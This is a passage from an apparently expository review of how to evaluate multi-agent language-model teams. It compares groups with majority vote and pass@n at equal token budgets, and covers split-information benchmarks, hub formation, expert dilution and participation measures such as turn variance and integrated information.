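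Using more problems also helps. An accuracy of 85% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gains from a better network. Reducing the standard error to one point takes almost 1,300 problems. Comparing groups on the same problems removes part of this error, so fewer problems may be enough.

Each model should take the same tasks alone, many times. For each task, researchers can then predict the group's score from its members' average solo score and the best solo score, and subtract this prediction from the group's actual score. The members' measured ability doesn't explain the remainder. If the remainders still correlate across tasks, some groups do better than their members' solo scores predict on many kinds of tasks, which would be evidence of a factor that belongs to the group. If the remainders don't correlate, ACI is a summary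 of the members' individual abilities.

The solo scores need to be precise, because any ability they miss will stay in the remainders and look like teamwork. Larger groups also use more computation, which could produce a shared remainder without any benefit from interaction. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* proposes a measure of collaboration gain meant to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of more computation.

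**The tasks should be harder and more varied.** Current models would get nearly everything right on some of these benchmarks. Krakauer notes that once models approach the ceiling, a benchmark has no variance left and is useless for factor analysis. The battery needs several tasks per ability, some open-ended tasks, and tasks where the members have different information.

Researchers should also check that the factors don't depend on a single task. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which studied how agents behave rather than how well they perform, used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors, then repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task each time. The smallest of its six factors was the least stable. The second component in the ACI data needs the same check, but the data cover only five tasks, so leaving one out could remove half the evidence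 for that component.

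## Testing whether interaction helped at equal cost

The most direct way to find out whether interaction helps is to compare a team with its own members working apart. This comparison needs only one team and a set of questions with known answers, whereas estimating a collective intelligence factor requires scores from many teams on many tasks.

Psychologists call such a gain an assembly bonus. The term, which dates from 1964, covers two standards: a group can beat its most capable member, or it can beat the combined results of its members working alone. The choice of standard can change the conclusion. In 1989, Larry Michaelsen and colleagues had students take a course test alone and then retake it immediately in groups. Of 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member. Scott Tindale and James Larson later went through the results question by question, counting a question as solved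 if at least one member had answered it correctly alone, and found that the groups never reached that standard.

A group can outscore its best member and still lose right answers that its members had before they talked. For example, on a ten-question test, Ann gets questions 1 to 6 right on her own, Ben gets 4 to 8 and Cat gets 7 to 9. After discussion, the group scores 8, two more than Ann. But at least one member had the right answer to each of nine questions beforehand, so the group lost at least one right answer and may have produced no new ones. Psychologists call this stricter standard "truth wins": a group meets it if it adopts the right answer whenever any member has it.

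Agents complicate the comparison because generating more tokens can make their answers more accurate. Running the same agent ten times on a question and taking a vote often beats a single attempt. A debate also makes every agent write several times, so if it does better than one agent, the extra writing could fully explain the improvement.

### Three levels at the same token budget

He and colleagues therefore grade a group against independent agents that together spend the same number of tokens. They divide the group's tokens by the average cost of one independent agent, which gives the number of agents, n, that the budget would pay for. If a lone agent writes 2,000 tokens on a question and the group writes 10,000, n is five. The group can reach three levels:

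- **Level 1:** it beats one agent.
- **Level 2:** it beats the majority vote of n independent agents.
- **Level 3:** it beats their pass@n, the chance that at least one of the n agents is right.

A group has to pass the levels in order, each by a statistically significant margin. Pass@n is the truth-wins standard with a price attached.

Suppose a group has a budget of five agents. Half of the questions are easy, and every agent solves them. On the other half, each agent has a 0.2 chance of being right, and all the wrong agents give the same tempting answer.

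- One agent scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.
- The vote is right on a hard question only if at least three of the five agents are, which has a probability of 0.058. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.058 = 0.53.
- At least one agent is right on a hard question with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, so pass@5 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.84.

Adding agents pulls the last two figures further apart:

| Independent agents | Majority vote | Pass@n |
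|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

Voting makes these agents worse than one agent alone, because it favors whatever answer the model gives most often. If the wrong answers were all different, two right answers would win, and the five-agent vote would score 0.67.

A group that talks and scores 0.70 on these questions beats both one agent and the vote, so it reaches level 2. But five agents that don't communicate, together with a very good judge, could have scored 0.84 at the same cost.

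No judge could go higher than that. Any rule that selects among independent answers has to return one of them. If all n answers are wrong, the rule is wrong too, however cleverly it weighs votes, confidence or the agents' written reasoning. If at least one is right, the best the rule can do is pick it. On every question, the rule's chance of being right is therefore at most the chance that some answer is right, and the same holds for the average over all questions. If an agent answers question x correctly with probability p, that limit is the average over questions of

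1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A group above the limit must have produced right answers that the independent agents would not have. He and colleagues attribute these answers to what the members exchanged. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because agents in a debate, unlike independent agents, also get a second chance to think. A good experiment needs a control in which agents revise their answers without seeing anyone else's.

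Deploying pass@n requires a way to check answers, so a group that beats the vote but not pass@n may still be the best system available. Guessing also inflates pass@n. With three options per question, eight agents choosing at random would have a pass@8 of 96%. The budget counts only the tokens that agents write, not the ones they read, which slightly favors groups whose members read a lot of each other's messages.

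### When every agent sees the whole question

Earlier methods did badly on tasks where every agent has all the information. He and colleagues tested debate, a shared message board and a coordinator on six benchmarks with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. None beat the vote on any benchmark. With a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, four agents debating graduate-level science questions scored 0.90, which was below a pass@n of about 0.95 and no better than one agent. The agents already had the same evidence, so their messages mostly repeated what the recipient knew.

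Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, connect results like these to a much older classification. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine:

| Task type | What determines the group's result | Example for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | One right answer, if the group recognizes it | Math problems |
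| Compensatory | The average of the members' estimates | Forecasts |
| Additive | The sum of the contributions | Listing ideas |
| Conjunctive | The weakest contribution | A chain of steps that must all work |
| Discretionary | Whatever weighting the group chooses | A team with a judge |

Pass@n is the score a group would get on a disjunctive task if it always recognized a right answer. McGrath's circle, which Woolley and colleagues used to choose their tasks, sorts tasks by what the group has to do. Steiner's task types, which include disjunctive tasks, are more useful here because they show what an additional member could contribute.

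Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 copies. On grade-school math, a single agent averaged 34.3% and pass@30 was 54.4%. Voting captured almost none of that potential gain, since going from two agents to thirty raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. As in the worked example, adding voters only makes the result converge on the model's most common answer.

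Letting agents read each other's answers and revise their own seemed to help far more, raising the score of five agents from 34.1% to 61.9% on the same problems. But the gain was 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 with 29, which would be surprising if the peers' ideas caused it. The prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, so revision gave most models their first real chance to reason before answering. Fortuna and Bertalanič think this probably caused much of the gain, but they didn't test agents revising alone. A single agent with five times the tokens gained 12.4 points, so extra reasoning accounts for some of the improvement.

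The compensatory tasks were Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging works well for human crowds because people err in different directions. Copies of one model tend to err in the same direction on a given question, and this shared bias made up about 87% of the squared error (measured in orders of magnitude). Even an infinitely large team could therefore remove only about 13% of that error. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth rose from 31.6% for one agent to 33.4% for thirty.

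Mixing models helped more on the Fermi problems than on the disjunctive tasks. On the Fermi problems, five small models from different developers had a lower error together than the best of them had alone. On the disjunctive tasks, the best mixed team scored 83.2%, while its strongest member scored 86.8% alone. Weak members can outvote a strong one, whereas averaging can cancel overestimates against underestimates. All 13 models have 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models.

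### When the facts are spread over the members

Interaction should help most on split-information tasks, where no member has enough facts to find the answer alone. Psychologists have used these tasks, called hidden profiles, since the 1980s. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of the human studies. It found that groups given these tasks talk more about facts everyone has than about facts only one member has, and that they choose the right option less often than groups whose members all have the full information.

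Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate: North Hill, East Town or West City. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

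- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The shared facts make North Hill look worst. The private facts rule out both alternatives, but only when the agents combine those facts in pairs. For example, the river level seems harmless until someone mentions the dam. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

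On three of these tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% before discussion to 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts from the start. Across the whole benchmark, 15 models averaged 30.1% in groups, while a single agent with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

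Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them. On 18 tasks, they forced every agent to share all its information in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini's starting figure is oddly low, since it scored 55% on the full benchmark, but even from 55% the gain would be large. The agents can reason well from the facts once they have them. A milder rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80% without telling the agents that anyone held private information.

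He and colleagues put several ways of organizing a group through their three levels on HiddenBench, using four Qwen3.8-27B agents. Each independent agent had the same facts as one member of the group:

| What members exchange | Accuracy | Budget in agents | Pass@n | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 0.369 | 8.6 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Answers and reasons, two-round debate | 0.688 | 8.8 | 0.70 | 2 |
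| Three-round debate, with a hint that facts are split | 0.841 | 11.1 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Only their private facts | 0.959 | 6.2 | 0.65 | 3 |

Forwarding facts beat pass@n by 0.31 and used the least compute of any method in the table. The debaters sent each other conclusions based on partial facts and adopted each other's conclusions instead of asking for the facts they lacked. Level 2 is easy to reach on these tasks because independent agents with partial facts mostly vote for the decoy, so a group can reach it with 37% accuracy.

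Groups that use fewer tokens are compared with a lower pass@n, so part of their margin over it can come from saving tokens. He et al. separate this effect from that of better answers. Fact forwarding's margin over pass@n was 0.231 larger than that of a two-round debate that included the hint. Most of this difference, 0.177, came from better answers, and the remaining 0.054 came from the smaller budget.

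On HiddenBench, a single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 0.942, almost as much as the group's 0.959. Level 3 on this benchmark therefore shows little more than that the members pooled their facts. If a designer can put all the facts into one agent's context, that is the better choice. Teams are more useful when that is impossible, for example when the material is too long for one agent. On DocSweep, where the answer is scattered over more documents than one agent can read, a group with assigned readers scored 0.930, compared with a pass@n of about 0.17.

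### Long tasks turn shared information into split information

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a good counterexample to the results so far, which suggest that a team cannot beat pass@n when everyone starts with the same information. The tasks were much longer than in the earlier studies. Qwen3.8-27B agents had 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or writing formal proofs. An automatic scorer checked every attempt, so running several independent agents and keeping the best result could achieve pass@n in practice.

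Teams of ten agents shared a forum for posting and reading notes. On eight of the 12 tasks, a team beat the best of ten independent agents that ran for the same time. For example, on a machine learning task, the team averaged 79.0 points and the best of ten averaged 69.1. This is effectively the level 3 comparison, although it equalizes running time rather than tokens.

All the agents started with the same description and tools. Over 12 hours, each one tried different things and learned which of them failed, and at first only that agent knew the results. The task therefore probably became a split-information task as the agents worked. This doesn't happen with a multiple-choice question, which agents finish before they learn anything worth sharing.

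Bigger teams were not always better. With 100 agents to spend, ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried the large team. They also beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten of the 12 tasks. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of several runs is

mean of one run + standard deviation × a

where a grows slowly with the number of runs. It is 1.54 for ten runs and 2.51 for a hundred. On the machine learning task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. For teams of ten the figures were 79.0 and 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1. The teams give up some luck and gain a much higher average. One team of 100 gets no benefit from luck at all, since it is a single run.

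### Recognizing a right answer

A group also has to notice when one of its members is right. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, studied this with a team of three different models: o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. One member reviewed the team's attempts at 15 competition math problems and wrote strategies for working together, such as having members check each other's solutions step by step. The team then used ten of these strategies, unchanged, on new problems, and one member picked the final answer from the results. These are the averages over five math and physics benchmarks:

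| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest member, one answer | 48.8% |
| Three copies of o3-mini with the same strategies | 56.0% |
| o3-mini playing every role itself, at about the team's budget | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' own answers | 59.0% |
| Mixed team | 66.7% |

The mixed team sometimes found answers that no member had found alone. On one problem, all three started with wrong answers. Then o3-mini supplied the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked it.

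However, the team may not reach level 3, because the perfect choice in the table picks from only three answers, one per member, while the team writes dozens of messages per problem. More attempts would raise that limit a lot. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a problem has a pass@3 of 27% but a pass@30 of 96%. The fairest comparison in the table is with o3-mini at the team's budget, which the team beats by eight points. Most of that gain seems to come from mixing models, because three copies of o3-mini talking to each other did slightly worse than one copy playing all the roles.

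On three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, a different mixed team scored 72.8%, barely above the 72.1% of one member working alone with the same budget. The team produced at least one right answer on 87.9% of the problems but often failed to choose it.

Pappu and colleagues argue that teams gain most when correct reasoning is easy to recognize. To measure this, they showed ten outside models one correct and one incorrect solution and counted how often the models picked the correct one. The eight benchmarks ranked in nearly the same order on this measure as on the team's gain over its strongest member (a rank correlation of 0.90). The idea is plausible and matches Steiner's condition for disjunctive tasks, but the measure is shaky. Guessing would give 0.50, and the models scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on six of the eight benchmarks and 0.42 on another. Most of the ten models were small or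 old, so they may have missed correct reasoning that the team could recognize.

### Two million agents that rarely reply

All these groups had instructions to work together. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents without such instructions on MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents. They posted tasks from accounts that looked like ordinary members. They count a group as collectively intelligent if it beats its best member, without adjusting for cost.

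The hardest tasks were 2,158 expert-level exam questions. At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of them, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. Two of the models behind the agents scored 7.0% and 15.7% when asked the questions directly. The discussions did worse mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments.

In another test, the facts needed to solve an easy math problem were split across separate comments. Only ten of 103 posts got a reply from a regular agent, but 11 of the 12 attempts to solve a problem were correct. Even requests to continue a count, by reading the last number and posting the next, went unanswered in 35 of 50 cases.

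These results are mainly evidence about participation, and only weak evidence about whether interaction helps the agents that take part. The agents had no reason to answer, and a platform uses almost no compute on a question when nobody replies. The comparison therefore gives more compute to the single model, which has to answer, whereas such comparisons usually give more to the group. On the 35 exam questions that got comments, the discussions reached the right answer 8.6% of the time, below the 14.3% and 20.0% that the two models scored alone, but 35 questions are too few to conclude much from.

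### Collaboration gain as a single number

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* expresses an equal-budget comparison as a single ratio, the collaboration gain:

Γ = performance of the team / best performance of a single agent with the same total budget

A value above 1 means that working together added something beyond the extra computation. Applying the formula to the results above shows how much depends on the denominator:

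| Team | Compared with | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team of three models | One member playing every role | 1.14 |
| Two-round debate on HiddenBench | Pass@n | 0.98 |
| Fact forwarding on HiddenBench | Pass@n | 1.48 |
| Fact forwarding on HiddenBench | One agent with all the facts | 1.02 |

The same fact-forwarding team gains 48% over a single agent without the private facts, but only 2% over one that has them. According to the paper, the baseline should be the strongest non-collaborative strategy that suits the task, but the researcher chooses it. The three levels are more transparent because they fix the baselines in advance. A ratio such as Γ can also mislead near the ends of the scale. Going from 2% to 4% accuracy gives a Γ of 2, while going from 90% to 99% gives only 1.1, even though it removes nine-tenths of the errors.

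Collaboration gain allows for an alternative that the levels miss, which is to give the whole budget to one agent that runs for longer. The vote and pass@n always divide the budget among separate attempts. Whether one long run is a stronger baseline depends on the task. In the study by Wang and colleagues, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average on the machine learning task only from 52.0 to 52.7. An evaluator should probably report the vote, pass@n and one long run, and state next to any ratio which baseline it uses.

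### Gains compared with a general factor

An equal-cost comparison largely removes the problem that undermined the ACI factor. Switching to a stronger model improves both the team and the independent agents, so the model's strength is no longer mistaken for teamwork. A designer who has already chosen a model can also use the comparison to test whether a debate is worth paying for.

But a gain on one task is weak evidence of a gain on the next, as with the human groups in *The Task Space*. The same kind of two-round debate between four copies of the same model beat the vote on HiddenBench but failed to beat a single agent on science questions. A team can therefore be called level 2 only on particular tasks, whereas a general factor is at least meant to predict performance on new ones.

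A group can also gain from working together and still do poorly, like the imaginary Team B and the message-board group on HiddenBench. For choosing a system, accuracy and cost matter more than the level.

Finally, both the vote and pass@n need answers that are clearly right or wrong, or at least a scorer that can rank every attempt. Contract negotiation has neither, and a majority vote over five different essays makes no sense. The evidence for a general factor was also weakest on ill-structured tasks like these, so we can't yet learn much about them from either approach.

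## Measuring who speaks and who is heard

A contract negotiation has no answer key, but an observer can still record who talks and how much. If that record predicted how well a group works, it would be an easy way to assess groups on tasks that nobody can score. Human groups that share the conversation more evenly tend to have a higher c, which is encouraging. Among AI agents, equal turn-taking is a much weaker sign of how well the group works, so a useful measure has to track what each member contributes and whether the others use it.

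### Speaking turns in human groups

In the 2010 research, some of the groups wore electronic badges from the MIT Media Lab that, according to MIT News, provided a complete record of their conversational patterns. Woolley and colleagues used the badges to count each member's speaking turns and calculated how much the counts varied within each group. The variance is 0 if three members take 10 turns each, and 50 if they take 20, 5 and 5.

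Variance in speaking turns correlated with c at −0.41 (p = 0.01), so groups in which a few people dominated the conversation tended to score lower. This correlation is stronger than the 0.26 for social sensitivity, but it comes from fewer groups. The correlation and p-value together imply about 40 groups, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.64 to −0.11.

Woolley and colleagues then put turn variance, social sensitivity and the share of women into one regression, and only social sensitivity was significant. They add that all three had similar predictive power, so the regression doesn't show that turn-taking is irrelevant. The sample was probably too small to separate the effects of the three.

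A follow-up from 2014, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, randomly assigned 68 groups of four to work face to face or by text chat. Instead of counting turns, David Engel and his co-authors measured how unevenly members shared the speaking time or, in the chat groups, the words typed:

| | Text chat | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 36 | 32 |
| Variance explained by the first factor | 41% | 49% |
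| Correlation of c with uneven communication | −0.41 | −0.30 |
| Correlation of c with total communication | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Correlation of c with the eyes test | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The correlation of −0.30 is in the same direction as in 2010, but with 32 groups it is significant only in a one-sided test. How much a group talked predicted c better than how evenly it talked. Once the regression included total communication and the eyes test, unevenness explained only another 2% of the variance in the chat groups and 5% in the others, and neither increase was significant. Bates and Gupta's studies and the later study of Australian pairs found no significant link.

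### Why equal turns might help

A member who never speaks can't pass on what only she knows. Suppose three people each hold one deciding fact, and each time someone speaks there is a 30% chance she mentions hers. If they split 12 turns evenly, all three facts come out 44% of the time, compared with 9% if one person takes 10 turns and the others take one each. Sharing the conversation also gives more people the chance to point out a mistake and makes it harder for one confident person to lead the group to a wrong answer.

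These reasons are plausible, but none of the studies assigned speaking turns at random, so perceptive people may simply be better at both sharing a conversation and working together. In the chat groups, uneven communication correlated with eyes-test scores at −0.45. Holding those scores fixed weakens the correlation between unevenness and c to about −0.2 in both the chat and face-to-face groups, which is too small to distinguish from zero in samples of this size.

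Poor performance could also cause unequal talking, since a group that is stuck may go quiet except for the one person who keeps trying. Or one member may do most of the talking because they are much more capable than the rest. Such a group might score poorly because the others are weak, and making its best member talk less would lower the score further. To test whether equal turns raise scores, researchers would have to impose them on randomly chosen groups.

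### Why turn variance fails for agents

In a typical debate between agents, the program calls every agent once per round, whether or not it has anything to add. Every agent therefore takes the same number of turns, so turn variance is zero in every group and can't predict anything. An evaluator could count words instead, but differences in length may reflect little more than how wordy the models the designer chose are.

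Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem in their study of the ACI factor. As a substitute for unequal speaking turns, they used the variance of degree, where an agent's degree is its number of connections in the network. In a full network of five, every agent has four connections, so the variance is 0. In a star of five, the central agent has four and the others have one each:

mean degree = (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6

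variance = (2.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 5 = 1.44

All 38 groups with full networks therefore have a value of 0, and all 30 star groups have a value of 1.44. Among those 68 groups, the measure only shows a group's network type, so it can't explain the 22-point range among star groups with the same five members.

Variance of degree was also a minor predictor. In the random forest, skill congruence (whether more able agents have more connections) accounted for more than 50% of the importance and average ability for 37%, which leaves at most 13% for all other predictors combined.

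Variance of degree also differs from the speaking-turn counts in the human studies, because it measures how unequal the agents' audiences are. In a star network, an agent at the edge writes as often as the central agent, but only the central agent receives its messages.

### Identical agents that formed hubs

When agents can't read everything, it can help to let one of them read more than the others. He et al. tested this on HiddenBench, where the deciding facts are split among four agents. Each agent could open only one message from another agent, but it could give that reading budget away. An agent that collected enough budget could read every fact and become a hub. Only an agent that held all the facts could post an analysis to everyone.

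The agents were identical copies of Qwen3.8-27B, and no one told them who should lead. They formed a hub in 34.5% of runs:

| Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B | Accuracy | Budget in agents |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers allowed | 0.496 | 20.3 |
| Transfers allowed | 0.677 | 21.3 |
| Transfers, after a round of planning | 0.822 | 18.3 |
| Hub chosen by the designer | 0.863 | 11.3 |

Allowing transfers raised accuracy by 18 points, and a rough calculation suggests that the hubs account for most of the gain. If the runs with a hub scored about 0.94, like a single agent with all the facts, and the others stayed at 0.496, the average would rise to 0.65.

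The result depends heavily on the model. Of the six that He and colleagues tested, only this model formed hubs regularly. Another, gpt-oss-120b, formed them in 4.5% of runs and gained 3.6 points, and the other four never formed any. Self-organization also took up about two-thirds of the agents' tokens, which went to negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. The self-organized groups beat a majority vote that used equal compute but not pass@n, while the designed hub beat both with about half the compute.

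The rules favored hubs, because an agent limited to one message can't otherwise collect four facts. So the experiment shows that concentration helps when attention is scarce, not that teams generally need a leader. The result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that equal participation is always better. An observer who counted only messages could miss the hub, because it differs from the other agents in how much it reads.

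### Equal voices and a diluted expert

Equal participation can hurt a team when one member knows much more than the others. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents the same moon-crash task as Rowe's student groups, which was to rank 15 items by their importance for survival. One agent in each team had the official reasoning behind the correct ranking. The agents talked for four rounds, with no assigned roles.

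The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's own. Telling the teams who the expert was didn't help, as their error was still 82% higher, although human teams in earlier research matched their expert once they knew who it was. A similar task set at sea gave similar results. These agents ran on two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may defer more sensibly.

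The transcripts suggest why. On the moon task, teams did worse when the non-experts proposed more compromises (the correlation with the team's shortfall was 0.55) and better when they deferred more often (−0.44). A simple average shows what compromise costs. Suppose that the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and three others rank it 5th:

average rank = (13 + 3 × 5) / 4 = 7

The expert has moved the group 2 places out of a possible 8, an influence of 25%. In a team of eight, the average would be 6 and the expert's influence 12.5%. This fits the finding that larger teams fell further behind their expert. Averaging reduces a saboteur's influence as much as an expert's, which fits a more welcome result, that one agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

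Influence defined this way is a useful measure in itself. When answers are numbers or rankings, an evaluator can record each member's opinion beforehand and measure how far the group moved toward it.

The study also covers five standard benchmarks, with teams of different and generally stronger models. The headline result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, but "best member" here means whichever model was best on each question. That is the truth-wins standard, and no single model meets it. The accuracies (in %) give a milder picture:

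| Benchmark | Team | Team told who knows most | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Expert exam (Humanity's Last Exam) | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

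Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so gaps of one or two points are too small to interpret. The teams clearly trailed the best single model only in math. When told which member was strongest on each question, they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, and their shortfall against the truth-wins standard shrank to between 4% and 24%. Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams mainly fail to use an expert, not to identify one. That holds for the moon task, but this hint helped a lot on most of the benchmarks. A deployed team wouldn't have the hint, because identifying the strongest member on a question requires knowing the right answer.

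Assigning roles may help avoid this problem. In one strategy used by the self-organizing teams that Pappu and colleagues later studied, three agents form a provisional consensus. One of them then acts as an auditor, comparing that consensus with everyone's original solutions and bringing back any well-supported point the group overlooked. The whole team must then rule on each point. The agents have unequal roles, but the team reconsiders a lone dissenter's point if it is well supported.

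### Following the facts through a conversation

An evaluator who knows which facts each member started with can check which ones reached the group. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay have to book the cheapest suitable hall for a conference of 260 people. All three know that North Hall is the cheapest, followed by Middle Hall and then South Hall. Dana also knows that North Hall has no step-free entrance, closes at six and has no working projector, any one of which rules it out. Eli knows that Middle Hall may hold no more than 200 people. Fay has no information of her own.

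The transcript has nine messages, three from each person. Dana mentions one problem with North Hall in each of her messages. Eli talks about prices twice and then gives the limit for Middle Hall. Fay agrees with Dana, sums up, and agrees with Eli. The group correctly books South Hall.

The first measure to compute is each member's share of the unique facts, meaning relevant facts that only one member held and that she told the others. Dana contributed three of the four, so her share is 75%. The next is what the group would have chosen without each member:

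| Member | Share of messages | Share of unique facts | Choice without this member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 33% | 75% | North Hall (wrong) |
| Eli | 33% | 25% | Middle Hall (wrong) |
| Fay | 33% | 0% | South Hall (right) |

Every member took the same number of turns, so turn variance is zero and the team is perfectly balanced by that measure. Almost all the facts came from Dana, but the group needed Eli just as much because his one fact was enough to change the decision. Counting each member's facts gives every fact equal weight, and removing a member to see whether the decision changes corrects for that.

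Removing one member at a time can also mislead, because it misses contributions that overlap. If Fay had also known and mentioned the limit for Middle Hall, the group would still have made the right choice if either Eli or Fay were removed, so both would appear to have contributed nothing. Shapley values account for such overlaps by averaging each member's effect over every possible subset of the team.

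Researchers can rerun a team of agents without one of its members, which is only a thought experiment with people. Deleting that agent's messages from the old transcript would leave their influence in place, because the other agents read them before replying. Answers also vary from run to run, so a single rerun is weak evidence. With 100 runs with the agent, 100 without it, and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. Removing an agent also removes its share of the computation, so a fairer test might be to replace it with a copy that has only the facts everyone shares.

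He and colleagues use a version that needs no reruns. They trace which messages a hub read and call a message necessary if the hub would have lacked one of the facts without it. This works because their program can check which facts each message contains. In an ordinary conversation, someone has to decide what counts as a fact and whether a paraphrase is new information or repetition.

### Integrated information

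Some measures skip the content and look for patterns in members' activity. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, borrowed one from neuroscience, where researchers had proposed it as a measure of consciousness. Integrated information, written Φ (phi), is the amount that a group's recent past reveals about its present beyond what its separate parts reveal about themselves:

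Φ = I(group before; group now) − I(part 1 before; part 1 now) − I(part 2 before; part 2 now)

I stands for mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about one thing from knowing another, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The two parts come from splitting the group where its members depend on each other least.

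For example, suppose that Ann speaks at random in half of all time steps, and Ben speaks exactly when Ann spoke in the step before. Neither person's own past helps predict what they do next, but the pair's past predicts Ben's next step perfectly because it includes what Ann just did. Φ is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If Ben also spoke at random, independently of Ann, Φ would be 0.

Engel and Malone calculated Φ for the 68 groups from the 2014 study. For each time step they recorded only who was speaking or typing, and for the face-to-face groups they compared each moment with the one two seconds earlier. Φ correlated with c at 0.37, or 0.29 without one borderline outlier. Uneven communication, which is much easier to calculate, correlated with c about as strongly in the same groups. Engel and Malone leave to future research whether Φ predicts anything that simple measures of participation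 do not.

This version of Φ fails for agents that take turns in a fixed order, for the same reason that turn variance does. With three agents in strict rotation, the group's past activity predicts its present activity perfectly, which gives 1.58 bits. The past activity of any two agents also predicts their present activity perfectly (1.58 bits), and the third agent's past partly predicts its present (0.25 bits). Φ is then 1.58 − 1.58 − 0.25 = −0.25, whatever the agents say to each other. Φ would need to be computed from something the protocol doesn't fix, such as which answer each agent currently supports.

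### Synergy without conversation

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies coordination among agents that never talk to each other. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are, and they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 500 and everyone guesses 60. The sum is too high, so everyone drops to 40, and now it is too low. Identical agents can swing back and forth for a long time, and they do better if some change their guesses while others keep theirs.

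Riedl divides the information that two agents' guesses carry about what happens next into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either agent alone, unique information is available from one agent but not the other, and synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, two coin flips carry purely synergistic information about whether they match, because seeing only one coin doesn't help predict the answer.

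The experiment tested three versions of the instructions, each on 200 groups of agents. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third gave them personalities and told them to think about what the others might do. The agents took on more distinct roles when they had personalities, and the most distinct roles when they were also told to think about the others, but success rates did not differ significantly.

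Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a team needs members who work toward the same goal and also do different things, which would explain why equalizing participation isn't enough. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses this result to argue that researchers should run such a test before they call a team more than the sum of its parts.

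The evidence comes from one unusual game, and the measure is too noisy to evaluate a single team. In Riedl's main test of whether the group carries information that its members don't, only about 3.5% of individual runs were significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance should produce. The effect became clear only when Riedl pooled hundreds of runs. The method also needs many time steps, so a three-round debate is too short for it. For a team like that, an evaluator will learn more by checking which facts reached the group and by rerunning the task with each member removed in turn.

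## Counting independent members when agents share weights

Removing one agent from a team of five copies of the same model often changes nothing, because the other four tend to give the same answer, right or wrong. The five agents may therefore provide little more than one independent opinion. The number of independent opinions depends on how strongly the agents' errors correlate, which researchers have now measured for many language models.

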